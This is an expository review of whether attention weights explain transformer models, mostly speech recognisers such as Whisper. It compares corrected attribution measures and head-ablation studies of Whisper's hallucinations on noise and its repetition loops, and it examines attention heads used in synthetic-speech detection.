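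For the first test they ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the word affects the output. The average rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings, was 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on messages about baseball and hockey. For the second test they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the trained ones but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01, and they often found some. In one negative review the trained attention highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same.

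When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65 on both the reviews and the sports messages. They suspect that the recurrent network causes the mismatch, because it mixes the words before attention weighs them. Speech transformers also mix frames before attention weighs them, in every layer but the first.

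*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) uses a test that is easier for attention to pass. It asks only whether the weights rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, so mixing before that layer can't count against attention. Serrano and Smith set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest, and compared the effect with that of removing a random weight. The largest weight usually mattered more. But in 84 to 90 percent of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the classifier's decision, even though the attention layer typically weighted ten or fewer sentences. They also removed several items in ranked order. In 10 of 16 models, ranking by gradients changed the decision with fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half of the documents. They conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

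Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the alternative weights of Jain and Wallace didn't belong to any trained model. An optimiser had made them up separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to give the original predictions with different attention. This worked, though the attention differed less than in the earlier experiment. They then handed the weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation:

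| Weights given to the simple network | F1 on film reviews | F1 on diabetes records |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| From the original model | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| From the model trained to attend differently | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights helped a network that had not produced them, so they contain information about which words matter. On a fourth dataset, about anaemia, however, the alternative weights did just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the datasets were poor tests of attention as an explanation, because the models hardly needed it. On one set of news articles, making all the weights equal lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960.

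Much of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, and a faithful one describes how the model reached its output. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can provide one explanation among several, but they accept that their results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation.

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue on practical grounds that a developer who wants to know which inputs mattered should use a saliency method, because it follows the whole computation from input to output, whereas attention weights describe one point along the way. Saliency methods have problems too. For example, deleting a word creates an unusual input, which may itself change the output. They also note that equal weights seriously harm machine translation, whereas random weights hardly affect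 text classification, so the early results may not carry over to models that need attention. Speech recognisers probably resemble translation systems in this respect.

Later literature has mostly stayed sceptical. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) tested whether attention helps people understand a model and concluded that it can't serve as an explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides had relied mainly on experiments rather than theory. Kadem and Zheng's review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), still treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses, which researchers must then test by intervening in the model.

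*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined attention in language models told not to use a particular word. Average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it did not, and attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over heads, so they could hide one head that behaves differently, but the averages themselves don't reveal the failure.

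### Four corrected measures

The simplest correction is the attention norm. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi and colleagues measure the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight. For one head,

$$N_{ij}=\big\lVert A[i,j]\,v_jW_O\big\rVert_2 ,$$

where $W_O$ is the part of the layer's output matrix that belongs to that head. This corrects for the size of the value vector but still leaves out the residual connection.

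A contribution matrix includes it. The version that Alastruey and colleagues use for speech adds up what all the heads deliver from frame $j$ to frame $i$, adds the frame's own vector when the two are the same, and then takes the length:

$$C_{ij}=\Big\lVert\sum_{h}A_h[i,j]\,v_j^hW_O^h+\mathbb{I}[i=j]\,x_i\Big\rVert_2 .$$

The vectors from different heads need to be added before the norm is taken. If one head delivers (1, 0) from a frame and another delivers (−1, 0) from the same frame, the average of their norms is 1, but the vectors sum to zero, so the frame contributes nothing. Even when the vectors are added first, contributions from two different frames can cancel each other while both still appear large in the matrix.

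Value zeroing tests the effect of a frame by removing what it supplies. The researcher runs the layer normally and records the output $\tilde{x}_i$, then sets the value vector of frame $j$ to zero, leaves every weight as it was, and runs the layer again to get $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$. The score is the cosine distance between the two outputs:

$$Z_{ij}=1-\cos\big(\tilde{x}_i,\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}\big).$$

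Value zeroing leaves the attention weights unchanged, so it avoids the problem with Reid's attention window, where the weights inside the window grew to make up for those outside. It also covers the feed-forward network, which the other measures leave out. Its main drawback is that it requires an extra run of the layer for every frame or word tested.

The measures give very different pictures of the example with frames A and B. For simplicity, the value-zeroing figures leave out the feed-forward network.

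| Measure | Frame A | Frame B | The frame's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight | 90% | 10% | not counted |
| Attention norm | 18% | 82% | not counted |
| Contribution matrix | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| Value zeroing | 5% | 95% | not counted |

Value zeroing gives more weight to B than the norm does because cosine distance grows with the square of the change when changes are small. It therefore makes the strongest sources stand out and can understate many weak ones.

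All three measures describe a single layer. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace information back through the layers below. It takes the mean map $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ of each layer, mixes it equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results:

$$R^{(\ell)}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar{A}^{(\ell)}+I\big)R^{(\ell-1)},\qquad R^{(0)}=I .$$

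Suppose that frame 1 in the earlier three-frame case attends only to itself in the first layer. Rollout then attributes 0.5 of frame 1's output to its own sound, 0.25 to frame 2 and 0.25 to frame 3, which reveals the indirect route. The standard version of rollout gives residual connections a fixed share of one half, although *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes rollout as ignoring them. A more serious weakness is that this share is the same for every frame and layer. Rollout also ignores the size of the value vectors, so it corrects for earlier mixing but not for the error that the attention norm removes.

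### French words that sound alike

To check these measures, researchers need a case where they know in advance which information a model should use. In French, *livre* (book) and *livres* (books) sound the same, so a recogniser has to use a nearby word such as *le* or *les* to tell which one to write. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) uses such pairs to compare raw attention weights with attention norms and value zeroing.

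They selected 1,000 recordings from the French test set of Common Voice. In 720 of them, a determiner shows whether a noun is singular or plural. In 257, a pronoun shows this for a verb, and in the other 23, a determiner and noun together show it for a verb. They tested three sizes of Whisper and two 24-layer wav2vec 2.0-type encoders, XLSR-53 and XLSR-1, fine-tuned with CTC. They used only recordings in which all five models correctly transcribed both the cue and the ambiguous word.

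Words covered 19 frames on average, so the researchers combined the scores of each word's frames into one score, and for value zeroing they set the value vectors of all of a word's frames to zero at once. They then rescaled the scores within each sentence to sum to one and measured the share of the ambiguous word's score that came from its cue.

In XLSR-53, attention norms and value zeroing showed the cue's share rising in the middle layers, most clearly in layers 10, 12 and 15. An untrained copy of the model had low shares in every layer. The raw weights were nearly uniform and revealed little. Averaging over heads can't fully explain this, because the attention norms were averaged over heads too.

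In the largest of the three Whisper models, which has 24 encoder layers, the encoder instead used the cue hardly more than an untrained one did, apart from a slight rise in layers 19 to 21 and 23 to 24. The decoder relied heavily on the cue, but took it mainly from the text it had already generated. When Whisper generates *livres*, *les* is already in the transcript.

Two further experiments support this account. Mohebbi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell singular from plural using the vectors of the ambiguous word. Accuracy rose sharply around layer 10 in the encoder-only models and at layer 20 in Whisper's encoder, where the corrected measures had found the cue. They also silenced the cue in the recording, which made the encoder-only models much less confident in the correct word but hardly changed Whisper's confidence. Whisper's confidence fell sharply when they blanked out the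 cue in its text instead.

The agreement between the corrected measures, the classifiers and the silencing is the best evidence in speech that raw weights can miss a dependence the model has. But it covers only one kind of dependence, with one cue per word and no failed transcriptions. It also doesn't rule out that the raw map of some individual head shows clear attention to determiners. Gopinath and Rodriguez averaged the raw weights of 12 heads when they searched for Turkish vowel harmony, so their failure to find it now looks like even weaker evidence that their model hadn't learned the rule.

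### The main diagonal in speech translation

The contribution matrices of Alastruey and colleagues show how much the residual connection can matter. In the 12-layer encoder of their speech translation model, the main diagonal holds around 65 percent of all contributions in each layer. They leave it out of their plots because it would hide the other contributions. On a map of raw attention weights, such a diagonal would mean that frames mostly attend to themselves. In a contribution matrix, it also includes each frame's own vector, which the residual connection passes on regardless of attention.

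The model seems less local when the main diagonal is excluded. For layers 4 to 12 of the English-German model, Alastruey and colleagues chose windows of 5 to 21 frames that appear to contain most of the relevant contributions and leave out 13 to 23 percent of the total. But if about 65 percent of the total lies on the main diagonal, only about 35 percent comes from other frames, and between a third and two-thirds of that lies outside the windows. The researchers kept full attention in the first three layers, which are less local still.

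Even so, for German, Spanish and Italian, the model trained with these windows scored within 0.04 points of the original on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Training may have made up for the missing contributions.

The 65 percent figure also casts doubt on rollout's fixed half. If frames pay almost no attention to themselves, rollout implies that only 0.02 percent of a frame's information stays in the same position through all 12 layers. Keeping 65 percent in each layer would leave about 0.6 percent, more than 20 times as much. Vector lengths are only a rough guide to shares of information, but rollout probably makes this encoder look more thoroughly mixed than it is.

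### Stripes from heads that do nothing

A vertical stripe may mark a frame that the whole recording depends on, or it may come from a head that is contributing little or nothing. Each row of attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add must still put its weight somewhere. It can put that weight on a position with a near-zero value vector, which adds almost nothing to the output.

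*Outlier Reduction with Gated Attention for Improved Post-training Quantization* (Wagner, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) plots an attention head from the 31st decoder layer of a large Whisper model. Most of the head's attention goes to the marker that tells Whisper to transcribe, but the marker's value vector is small, so the head leaves most positions almost unchanged. A few positions give some weight to other pieces of text and are updated. The plot covers one recording, but the researchers report similar patterns in all decoder layers and heads.

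Doing nothing in this way has a side effect. The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so to keep nearly all its weight on the marker a head needs very large differences between scores. Wagner and colleagues link this to extreme numbers elsewhere in the network, which cause large rounding errors when engineers store a model's numbers in 8 bits to save memory. They trained smaller versions of Whisper with a gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the output of attention. A gate near 0 lets a head do nothing wherever its attention goes. These are the word error rates for the version with 24 encoder layers:

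| Test set | Full precision, no gate | Full precision, gate | 8-bit, no gate | 8-bit, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, easier | 7.0% | 6.3% | 9.7% | 7.7% |
| LibriSpeech, harder | 13.1% | 12.7% | 18.4% | 14.4% |
| VoxPopuli (political speeches) | 13.7% | 12.6% | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| TED-LIUM (talks) | 13.6% | 14.3% | 19.7% | 15.5% |

The gate makes little consistent difference at full precision but prevents much of the loss at 8 bits. Kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the outliers are, also fell from 105 to 43. This fits the idea that heads had been using the marker to do nothing, although the study doesn't report whether the stripes faded with the gate.

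At least some stripes in speech models carry information, since the vertical heads of Yang and colleagues helped with speaker recognition. Stripes on silence are harder to interpret. Silent frames might hold information about the whole recording, or they might have tiny value vectors and serve the same purpose as Whisper's marker. The phoneme grids of Yang and colleagues and of Shim and colleagues sum only the attention weights, so they can't distinguish these two possibilities, though attention norms for the same heads could.

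### Sinks that appear during fine-tuning

Some recognisers feed sound, and sometimes video of the speaker's lips, into a large language model. The first token usually acts as an attention sink in these models, as in language models generally. Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, found further sinks at later positions, which appeared only when the language model was trained to recognise speech. They fall on tokens with little content, such as prompt tokens and the markers around the audio and video.

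From the second layer on, the vectors of the new sinks point in almost the same direction as the first token's vector. When the researchers rotated a sink's vector towards an ordinary token's, the sink disappeared, and when they rotated an ordinary token's vector towards the first token's, that token became a sink. A stripe at these positions therefore reflects a resemblance to the first token, regardless of the nearby sound or image.

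To remove the extra sinks, Anand and colleagues added a training penalty for any token whose vector points along the same line as the first token's. They then measured word error rates at different levels of compression, meaning the number of sound or video frames averaged into one token.

| Input | Frames per token | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 2.62% | 2.61% |
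| Sound | 16 | 4.83% | 3.91% |
| Sound | 32 | 12.92% | 11.50% |
| Video | 1 | 25.84% | 25.63% |
| Video | 5 | 45.19% | 34.08% |
| Sound and video | 4 and 2 | 2.44% | 2.42% |
| Sound and video | 16 and 5 | 4.15% | 3.72% |

At low compression, the extra sinks do almost no harm. The penalty helps when each token represents a longer stretch of speech, most of all for lip-reading. Anand and colleagues suggest that when few informative tokens are left, the sinks draw attention away from the speech.

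In the researchers' own comparison, a method that redistributes attention away from such sinks without changing the vectors lowered the error rate at 32 frames per token only from 12.92 to 12.81 percent. Much of the penalty's benefit may therefore come from keeping the tokens' vectors distinct, and the stripes on the map may be a symptom. The comparison is imperfect because the redistribution method adjusts only some heads and involves no retraining. The researchers also chose the best-performing of three penalty strengths, which could make the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

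### Entropy-guided rollout

Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, combine several of these corrections in a method called LEAF-X, which estimates how much each frame contributed to each piece of text. It starts from the attention between text and sound. For each head, it calculates the entropy $H$ of the row of weights over $T$ frames, and gives the head a weight of

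$$w=\left(1-\frac{H}{\log T}\right)^{1/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the method favours focused heads. With $\tau=1$ and 1,500 frames, a head that attends to a single frame gets a weight of 1, one that spreads evenly over 15 frames gets 0.63, and one that spreads evenly over all frames gets 0. The method averages the heads with these weights and combines the layers by a form of rollout. It can also multiply the attention by its gradient, and weight each layer by how much the model suffers without it.

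The main test of faithfulness removes the frames that an explanation ranks highest and measures how quickly the model's confidence in its text falls. Lower scores are better. For a large Whisper model on LibriSpeech, LEAF-X scores 0.45, the best rival 0.51 and raw attention 0.58. Ranjan and colleagues estimate that such scores vary by 0.03 to 0.07 between runs. LEAF-X is probably better than raw attention, but its 0.06 lead over the best rival could be noise.

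The score is hard to interpret. The appendix defines the underlying quantity as the drop in the text's log-probability, which should be larger for a better explanation, but doesn't explain how it becomes a score where lower is better. The scores are also rescaled between an unstated minimum and maximum. These can't be the values for the best and worst methods in the table, which would then score 0 and 1. Percentages on such a scale mean little, and the "32% improved faithfulness" in the abstract matches neither the 22% reduction from raw attention nor the 12% reduction from the best rival.

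The comparison also has no random baseline. Removing any large part of a recording makes recognition harder, and only a comparison with random removal would show how much of the damage is due to which frames were chosen. Xu and colleagues included this control when they dropped frames from Whisper, which made their result much easier to judge.

Favouring low-entropy heads is also a problem because a head can be very focused and still contribute almost nothing to the output. A head that puts all its attention on one frame with a tiny value vector gets the highest possible weight. The gradient step should reduce this error, since changing that head's attention barely affects the output, but the basic version of LEAF-X omits the step. As described, the method also does not trace how the encoder mixes information across frames. It converts each encoder position directly into a time in the recording,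 although the vector at that position may contain information from much earlier or later sound.

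## The view that only removing or altering a head shows what it does

Attention norms and value zeroing estimate what one frame passes to another, but a frame can receive information that never affects the transcript. Interventionists therefore change the model and measure how its output changes. If switching off a head changes no transcript, the model didn't need that head for those recordings, however striking its attention map looks. Kadem and Zheng defend this position for text models and describe two tests that follow from it. Removing the parts identified as important in an explanation should do a lot of damage, and removing the other parts should do little.

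### Four ways to intervene

The simplest intervention sets a head's output to zero, either directly or by setting its attention weights to zero. This tests whether the model needs the head while all its other heads are working.

The effect of zeroing a head depends on where in the computation the zero is applied. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) replaces all of a head's scores with a large negative number before the softmax, on the assumption that the weights will approach zero. But the softmax gives equal scores equal weights, whatever the number. Unless the code handles this case separately, the method makes the head perfectly global instead of removing it.

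Zeroing a head's output can also go wrong if done after the layer's output matrix, which mixes contributions from all the heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a slice of this mixed result, and compared it with the correct method on GPT-2 small, a text model with 144 heads. The two methods' estimates of each head's importance had a correlation of only 0.057, and their five top-ranked heads did not overlap.

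A researcher can also rank a layer's heads by how much removing each one hurts performance, then keep the top few and zero the rest. This tests whether those few heads are enough by themselves, which removing one head at a time can't show.

Patching replaces a head's output with one from another run of the model. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, write the new activation as

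$$\tilde{a}=(1-\alpha)\,a^{\text{orig}}+\alpha\,a^{\text{ref}},$$

where $a^{\text{orig}}$ comes from the recording under study, $a^{\text{ref}}$ comes from a reference recording, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the replacement. The same method works on a whole layer or on the vector at one position.

Patching can also run in the opposite direction, to find out what restores a lost answer. Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, replace a recording with silence and then insert vectors from the original run. They measure the recovery rate,

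$$\mathrm{RR}=\frac{P_{\text{patched}}-P_{\text{silent}}}{P_{\text{original}}-P_{\text{silent}}},$$

where each $P$ is the probability of the correct answer. If the probability is 0.9 with the original sound, 0.3 with silence and 0.75 after patching, the recovery rate is 0.75. The inserted vectors then carry much of the information that distinguishes the two runs.

That conclusion depends on the reference. Silence isn't always neutral for speech models, although Chen and colleagues call it a neutral choice that avoids provoking invented answers. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) gave a large Whisper model 42 clips of quiet room noise, and it produced words for 61.9 percent of them.

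### Three head numbers, 96 heads

The best-known use of head removal in speech recognition concerns the tendency to produce text when no one is speaking. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ran a large Whisper model on UrbanSound8K, which contains 8,732 clips of city noise. The correct transcript for each clip is empty, but Whisper produced text for 99.97 percent of them, and in more than half of those cases it output "so". A Conformer recogniser trained with CTC produced text for 13.52 percent of the clips.

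The researchers masked the decoder's self-attention heads by number, from 0 to 19. Masking number 1 lowered the rate the most, by more than 30 percent. They then masked combinations and used LibriSpeech to check how well the model still recognised real speech.

| Head numbers masked | Noise clips with text | Word error, easier LibriSpeech | Word error, harder LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
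| 1 and 6 | 50.16% | 5.70% | 5.48% |
| 1 and 11 | 70.03% | 3.80% | 6.07% |
| 6 and 11 | 57.08% | 2.37% | 4.66% |
| 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that three of 20 heads account for over 75 percent of the hallucinations. However, this model's decoder has 20 self-attention heads in each of its 32 layers. The fine-tuning described below covers heads 1, 6 and 11 "of each decoder layer", and the masking evidently did the same. Each head number therefore refers to 32 heads, one per layer, and the best combination of three numbers removed 96 heads.

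Heads in different layers that share a number have nothing else in common. The experiment can't show whether all 96 heads contribute to the fault or only a few, and it gives no reason to think that "head 1" has a consistent role. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) nevertheless repeats the shorthand that only 3 of 20 decoder heads are responsible.

The 75 percent also cannot be divided among the three head numbers. Masking 11 along with 1 made the fault slightly more common than masking 1 alone, but adding 11 when 1 and 6 were already masked lowered the rate by 26 points. If each number's effect is measured with the other two already masked, the three effects add up to 105 points, although masking all three lowered the rate by only 76. The effects on speech accuracy don't add up either, since masking all three reduced accuracy on the easier LibriSpeech set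 less than masking only 1 and 6.

Removing three random heads from each layer, many times over, would show how often such damage makes Whisper produce less text from noise. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether heads 1, 6 and 11 are special or whether removing them is the most effective of many possible ways to disturb the decoder.

The single-number results are also limited by a ceiling. The hallucination rate before masking was 99.97 percent, so only three clips had an empty transcript, and masking could increase hallucination by three clips at most. Wang and colleagues report such an increase for each of the other 12 numbers, and take it as a sign that those heads handle noise well. Huang recommends measuring probabilities when a result is this close to its ceiling. For Whisper, the probability of ending the transcript immediately could reveal changes that a count of empty transcripts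 misses.

### Repairing the fault by training

Wang and colleagues next kept all the heads but retrained heads 1, 6 and 11 in every layer on 105 hours of noise and music with blank transcripts. After five passes through the data, the share of noise clips for which the model produced text had fallen to 15.51 percent. Word error on the easier LibriSpeech set was 2.19 percent, almost as low as before. Retraining the whole decoder for three passes cut that share to 0.01 percent, but the model could no longer transcribe speech and its word error rose to 100 percent.

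Training a few heads is safer than training the whole decoder on blanks. But the study didn't retrain any other set of 96 heads, so the benefit may come from changing fewer parameters, whichever heads they belong to.

Zolkepli's work, published in September 2026, reduces the same fault by changing the training data. It compares 33 pairs of fine-tuned Whisper models. One model in each pair learned mainly from non-speech clips with blank transcripts, and from some ordinary speech. The other also learned from 22,845 correctly transcribed synthetic recordings of phrases Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". Adding these recordings reduced invented words on real voice-free audio in 31 pairs, and in 32 pairs it helped the model recognise those phrases when someone said them.

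The best model output words for 47.8 percent of the voice-free clips, down from 99.9 percent, and recovered 82.7 percent of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8 percent. It was somewhat worse at ordinary transcription. Word error on the easier LibriSpeech set rose from 3.5 to 4.1 percent, and the average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5 to 39.8 percent.

These results raise a doubt about Calm-Whisper, which learned only from blank transcripts. Among Zolkepli's models trained without the synthetic phrases, those that had a word error rate of 4 percent or less on LibriSpeech recovered at most 60.2 percent of the spoken phrases. Their errors in other languages also rose sharply. Calm-Whisper's good LibriSpeech score therefore doesn't rule out similar damage, and Wang and colleagues didn't test it on short stock phrases or other languages.

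Zolkepli also compared training attention alone with training both attention and the feed-forward networks. With the synthetic phrases included, adding the feed-forward networks reduced invented words in all 15 matched comparisons, by a median of 13.3 percentage points. Zolkepli concludes that learning to stop "lives in the feed-forward layers". That goes too far, because Zolkepli never trained the feed-forward networks alone, and Wang and colleagues got a large reduction by training only attention heads. Training one part of a model can also correct a fault that arises in another.

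### Four interventions on one fault

Researchers have also reduced these hallucinations without removing heads or retraining Whisper. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) used an additional network to split the encoder's vectors into thousands of features, then adjusted ten of them. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) removed four directions from the vectors in one decoder layer whenever Whisper estimated at least a 5 percent probability that no one was speaking.

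| Change to the large Whisper model | Place | Noise clips with text | Word error, easier LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking three head numbers (Wang and colleagues) | decoder, all layers | 99.97% → 24.10% | 2.12% → 3.57% |
| Retraining three head numbers (Wang and colleagues) | decoder, all layers | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% |
| Adjusting features (Aparin and colleagues) | encoder, layers 26 and 32 | 95.98% → 19.88% | 2.11% → 3.70% |
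| Removing directions (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | decoder, layer 28 | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% |

All four rows use the same clips, but the starting rates differ because the studies count hallucinations differently. For example, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala count only text that gets past Whisper's own silence filter. The rows are therefore a poor basis for comparing the methods.

Preventing an error by changing one part of a model isn't enough to locate the fault, because a chain of steps can fail at several points and blocking any one of them may prevent the error. Changing the encoder works about as well as masking decoder heads and raises English word error by a similar amount. It also raised the character error rate on one Chinese test from 9.29 to 59.92 percent, partly because the added network was not trained on Chinese speech. Aparin and colleagues infer that the fault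 is already visible in the encoder's output and doesn't arise only when the decoder generates text.

### One head out of 640

Glazer and colleagues studied a different fault, in which Whisper repeats a word or phrase over and over. They collected 102 English and Japanese recordings that tended to cause it. They then zeroed or patched the outputs of self-attention, cross-attention and the feed-forward network in each of the decoder's 32 layers, using clean speech without repetition as the reference.

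Only changes to cross-attention had a measurable effect. Patching it in layer 23 resolved 76 percent of cases, and layer 18 accounted for another 13 percent. Targeting only head 13 in layer 18 suppressed repetition by 78.1 percent. Head 13 here means a single head in one layer, out of 640 cross-attention heads, so the result is much more specific than Calm-Whisper's. Changing the other two components had no measurable effect, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance breaks the loop.

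The paper doesn't define the 78.1 percent or state whether it comes from zeroing or patching. The figure can't be a simple share of the 102 recordings, since 79 of them would be 77.5 percent and 80 would be 78.4. The researchers suggest that engineers could adjust the head without harming ordinary transcription, but they don't report word error on ordinary speech after changing it. They also appear to have found the head and measured its effect on the same recordings, which tends to overstate the effect of the best of many candidates.

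Their explanation is that cross-attention loses its connection to the sound, after which self-attention keeps the repetition going. In a trace of one repetitive transcript, the cross-attention output in layer 18 starts large and then declines, while the self-attention output stays high. Patching from clean speech could restore the connection. It is less clear why zeroing a head that links text to sound would help, unless the head was supplying misleading information, for instance by continuing to attend to the same moment in the audio. A cross-attention map of head 13 during a loop could help show whether the head had lost its connection to the sound or was supplying misleading information.

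Other evidence also connects repetition to the decoder. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) masked 30 percent of the sound in a set of recordings and classified the extra words that each model inserted. Repetition loops made up 86 percent of insertions in a small Whisper model and 35 percent in a large one, but less than 2 percent in wav2vec 2.0, which has no text-generating decoder. Having such a decoder isn't enough to cause loops, though. Among recognisers built around large language models, Granite-Speech often fell into loops and Qwen3 almost never did. The paper links this difference to how strongly each model compresses the sound.

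### Heads that help and heads that interfere

Mallat and colleagues both removed heads and tested small groups of them. They left WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, each with 12 layers of 12 heads, unchanged and trained a simple classifier on each layer's time-averaged output to separate genuine from synthetic speech. The synthetic speech came from eight systems in training and eight others in testing. They measured performance by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector rejects genuine speech as often as it accepts fakes.

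The best layers were layer 7 in WavLM, with an error rate of 5.4 percent, and layer 5 in wav2vec 2.0, with 6.4 percent. The researchers removed each head in these layers by zeroing its columns in the output matrix, which avoids the mistake that Huang describes. In WavLM, removing head 8, 0 or 6 worsened detection the most, by 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points each, while removing some of the others improved it.

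They then ranked the heads on one random sample of recordings and tested removing groups of them on two others. Removing WavLM's three lowest-ranked heads lowered the error rate from 5.66 to 4.92 percent, and removing four in wav2vec 2.0 lowered it from 6.85 to 5.31 percent. Most of the improvement came on the systems whose fakes were hardest to detect. Because the researchers ranked and tested the heads on different recordings, chance selection is much less likely to explain the improvement than in the study of Whisper's repetition.

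The pattern also held for 16 newer speech generators. Removing WavLM's heads 0 and 8 raised the error rate by 2.1 to 2.6 points, and removing interfering heads from wav2vec 2.0 lowered it by 2 to 3 points. On the generators used in training, the error rate was already close to zero and no head seemed to have any effect, so testing only on those would have been misleading.

A classifier can identify the generating system from the output of any head in WavLM's layer 7. But when used alone to separate real from fake speech, the best head had an error rate of 11.3 percent, about twice that of the whole layer.

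"Interfering" describes a head's effect on one detector. The researchers trained the classifier on the intact layer and didn't retrain it after removing heads. A head may interfere because the classifier learned to rely on a clue that helped it detect fakes from the systems in its training data but misleads it on fakes from newer systems. The same head could still be useful for recognising speech, or for a classifier trained on more varied fakes.

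### Synthetic speech draws more focused attention

Mallat and colleagues also examined the attention maps without removing anything. Attention entropy was lower for synthetic speech than for genuine speech, by up to 0.15 bits in WavLM and 0.20 in wav2vec 2.0. The difference was significant in 130 of WavLM's 144 heads and 132 of wav2vec 2.0's 144. It was largest in the layers where the classifiers worked best, and layers with larger differences tended to have lower error rates (rank correlations of −0.87 and −0.76, respectively).

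To see how useful this difference is, they trained a new classifier on just 144 numbers per recording, the average entropy of each head.

| Information given to the classifier | WavLM, equal error rate | wav2vec 2.0, equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full output of the best layer | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| Entropy of all heads, trained on the original eight systems | 5.95% | 9.69% |
| Entropy of all heads, trained on seven of the test systems and tested on the eighth | 2.98% | 3.49% |

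For WavLM, a classifier that uses only attention entropy detects unfamiliar fakes almost as well as one that uses the full output of layer 7. This is strong evidence that attention maps can contain useful information about a recording. But the entropy classifier draws on all 12 layers, so the comparison doesn't show that layer 7's maps contain nearly as much information as its output. For wav2vec 2.0, the entropy classifier makes about 50% more errors than the output classifier. The bottom row is an easier test because the training and test systems belong to the same generation.

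Mallat and colleagues suggest that synthesis leaves brief flaws in the sound and that heads focus on those moments. They ruled out one simpler explanation by showing that attention in the best detector heads hardly correlates with loudness. But they didn't test whether the attended frames contain flaws, and differences in pauses or recording conditions could also affect entropy. Altering the frames suspected of containing flaws would test their explanation directly.

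The entropy signature is also a poor guide to which heads matter. It appears in about nine out of ten heads, including many whose removal hardly affects detection.

### When other heads compensate

Redundancy is a serious problem for studies that remove one head at a time. If two heads supply the same information, removing either one may do nothing, and both will look unimportant. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) gives an example from a text model. Removing four heads together lowered accuracy on a test from 0.843 to 0.151, a loss of 0.69. Removing them singly gave 0.831, 0.807, 0.772 and 0.596, and these losses add up to only 0.37. Removing four other heads from the same layer left accuracy at 0.847, so the number of heads removed can't explain the damage.

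Later layers can also change their behaviour when a head is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one attention layer in a language model, a later one appears to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation by comparing a head's direct contribution with the effect of removing it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

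A model can partly compensate for a removed head without having a backup head. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that one head in GPT-2 small suppresses whichever word the model is currently predicting. When removing an earlier head weakens the prediction, this head suppresses it less, which offsets part of the loss.

These measurements come from text models, but the same problem probably affects speech models. Removing layers from Whisper one after another showed that a layer's importance depends on which others remain. In the repetition study, intervening on any single layer leaves most of the decoder in place, so self-attention may contribute to loops in a way that no one-layer intervention reveals. The problem is smaller for Mallat and colleagues because their classifier reads the altered layer directly, so no later layer can compensate. Other heads in the same layer still can,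 which is why they also tested groups of heads.

### States the model has never been in

Removing a head can also make it look more important than it is. A head never outputs exactly zero during training, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers unfamiliar input. Suppose a head's output is (5, 0.1) for one recording and (5, −0.1) for another. Only the second number carries information about the recording, but zeroing the head also removes the constant 5, which later layers were trained to work with. Replacing the output with its average, (5, 0), removes the information but keeps the 5.

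Averaging can produce a vector that no real recording would. Inserting the head's output from a randomly chosen recording avoids this but brings in unrelated information. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats the three methods as different amounts of the same intervention, so a head's apparent importance can depend on which method the researcher picks.

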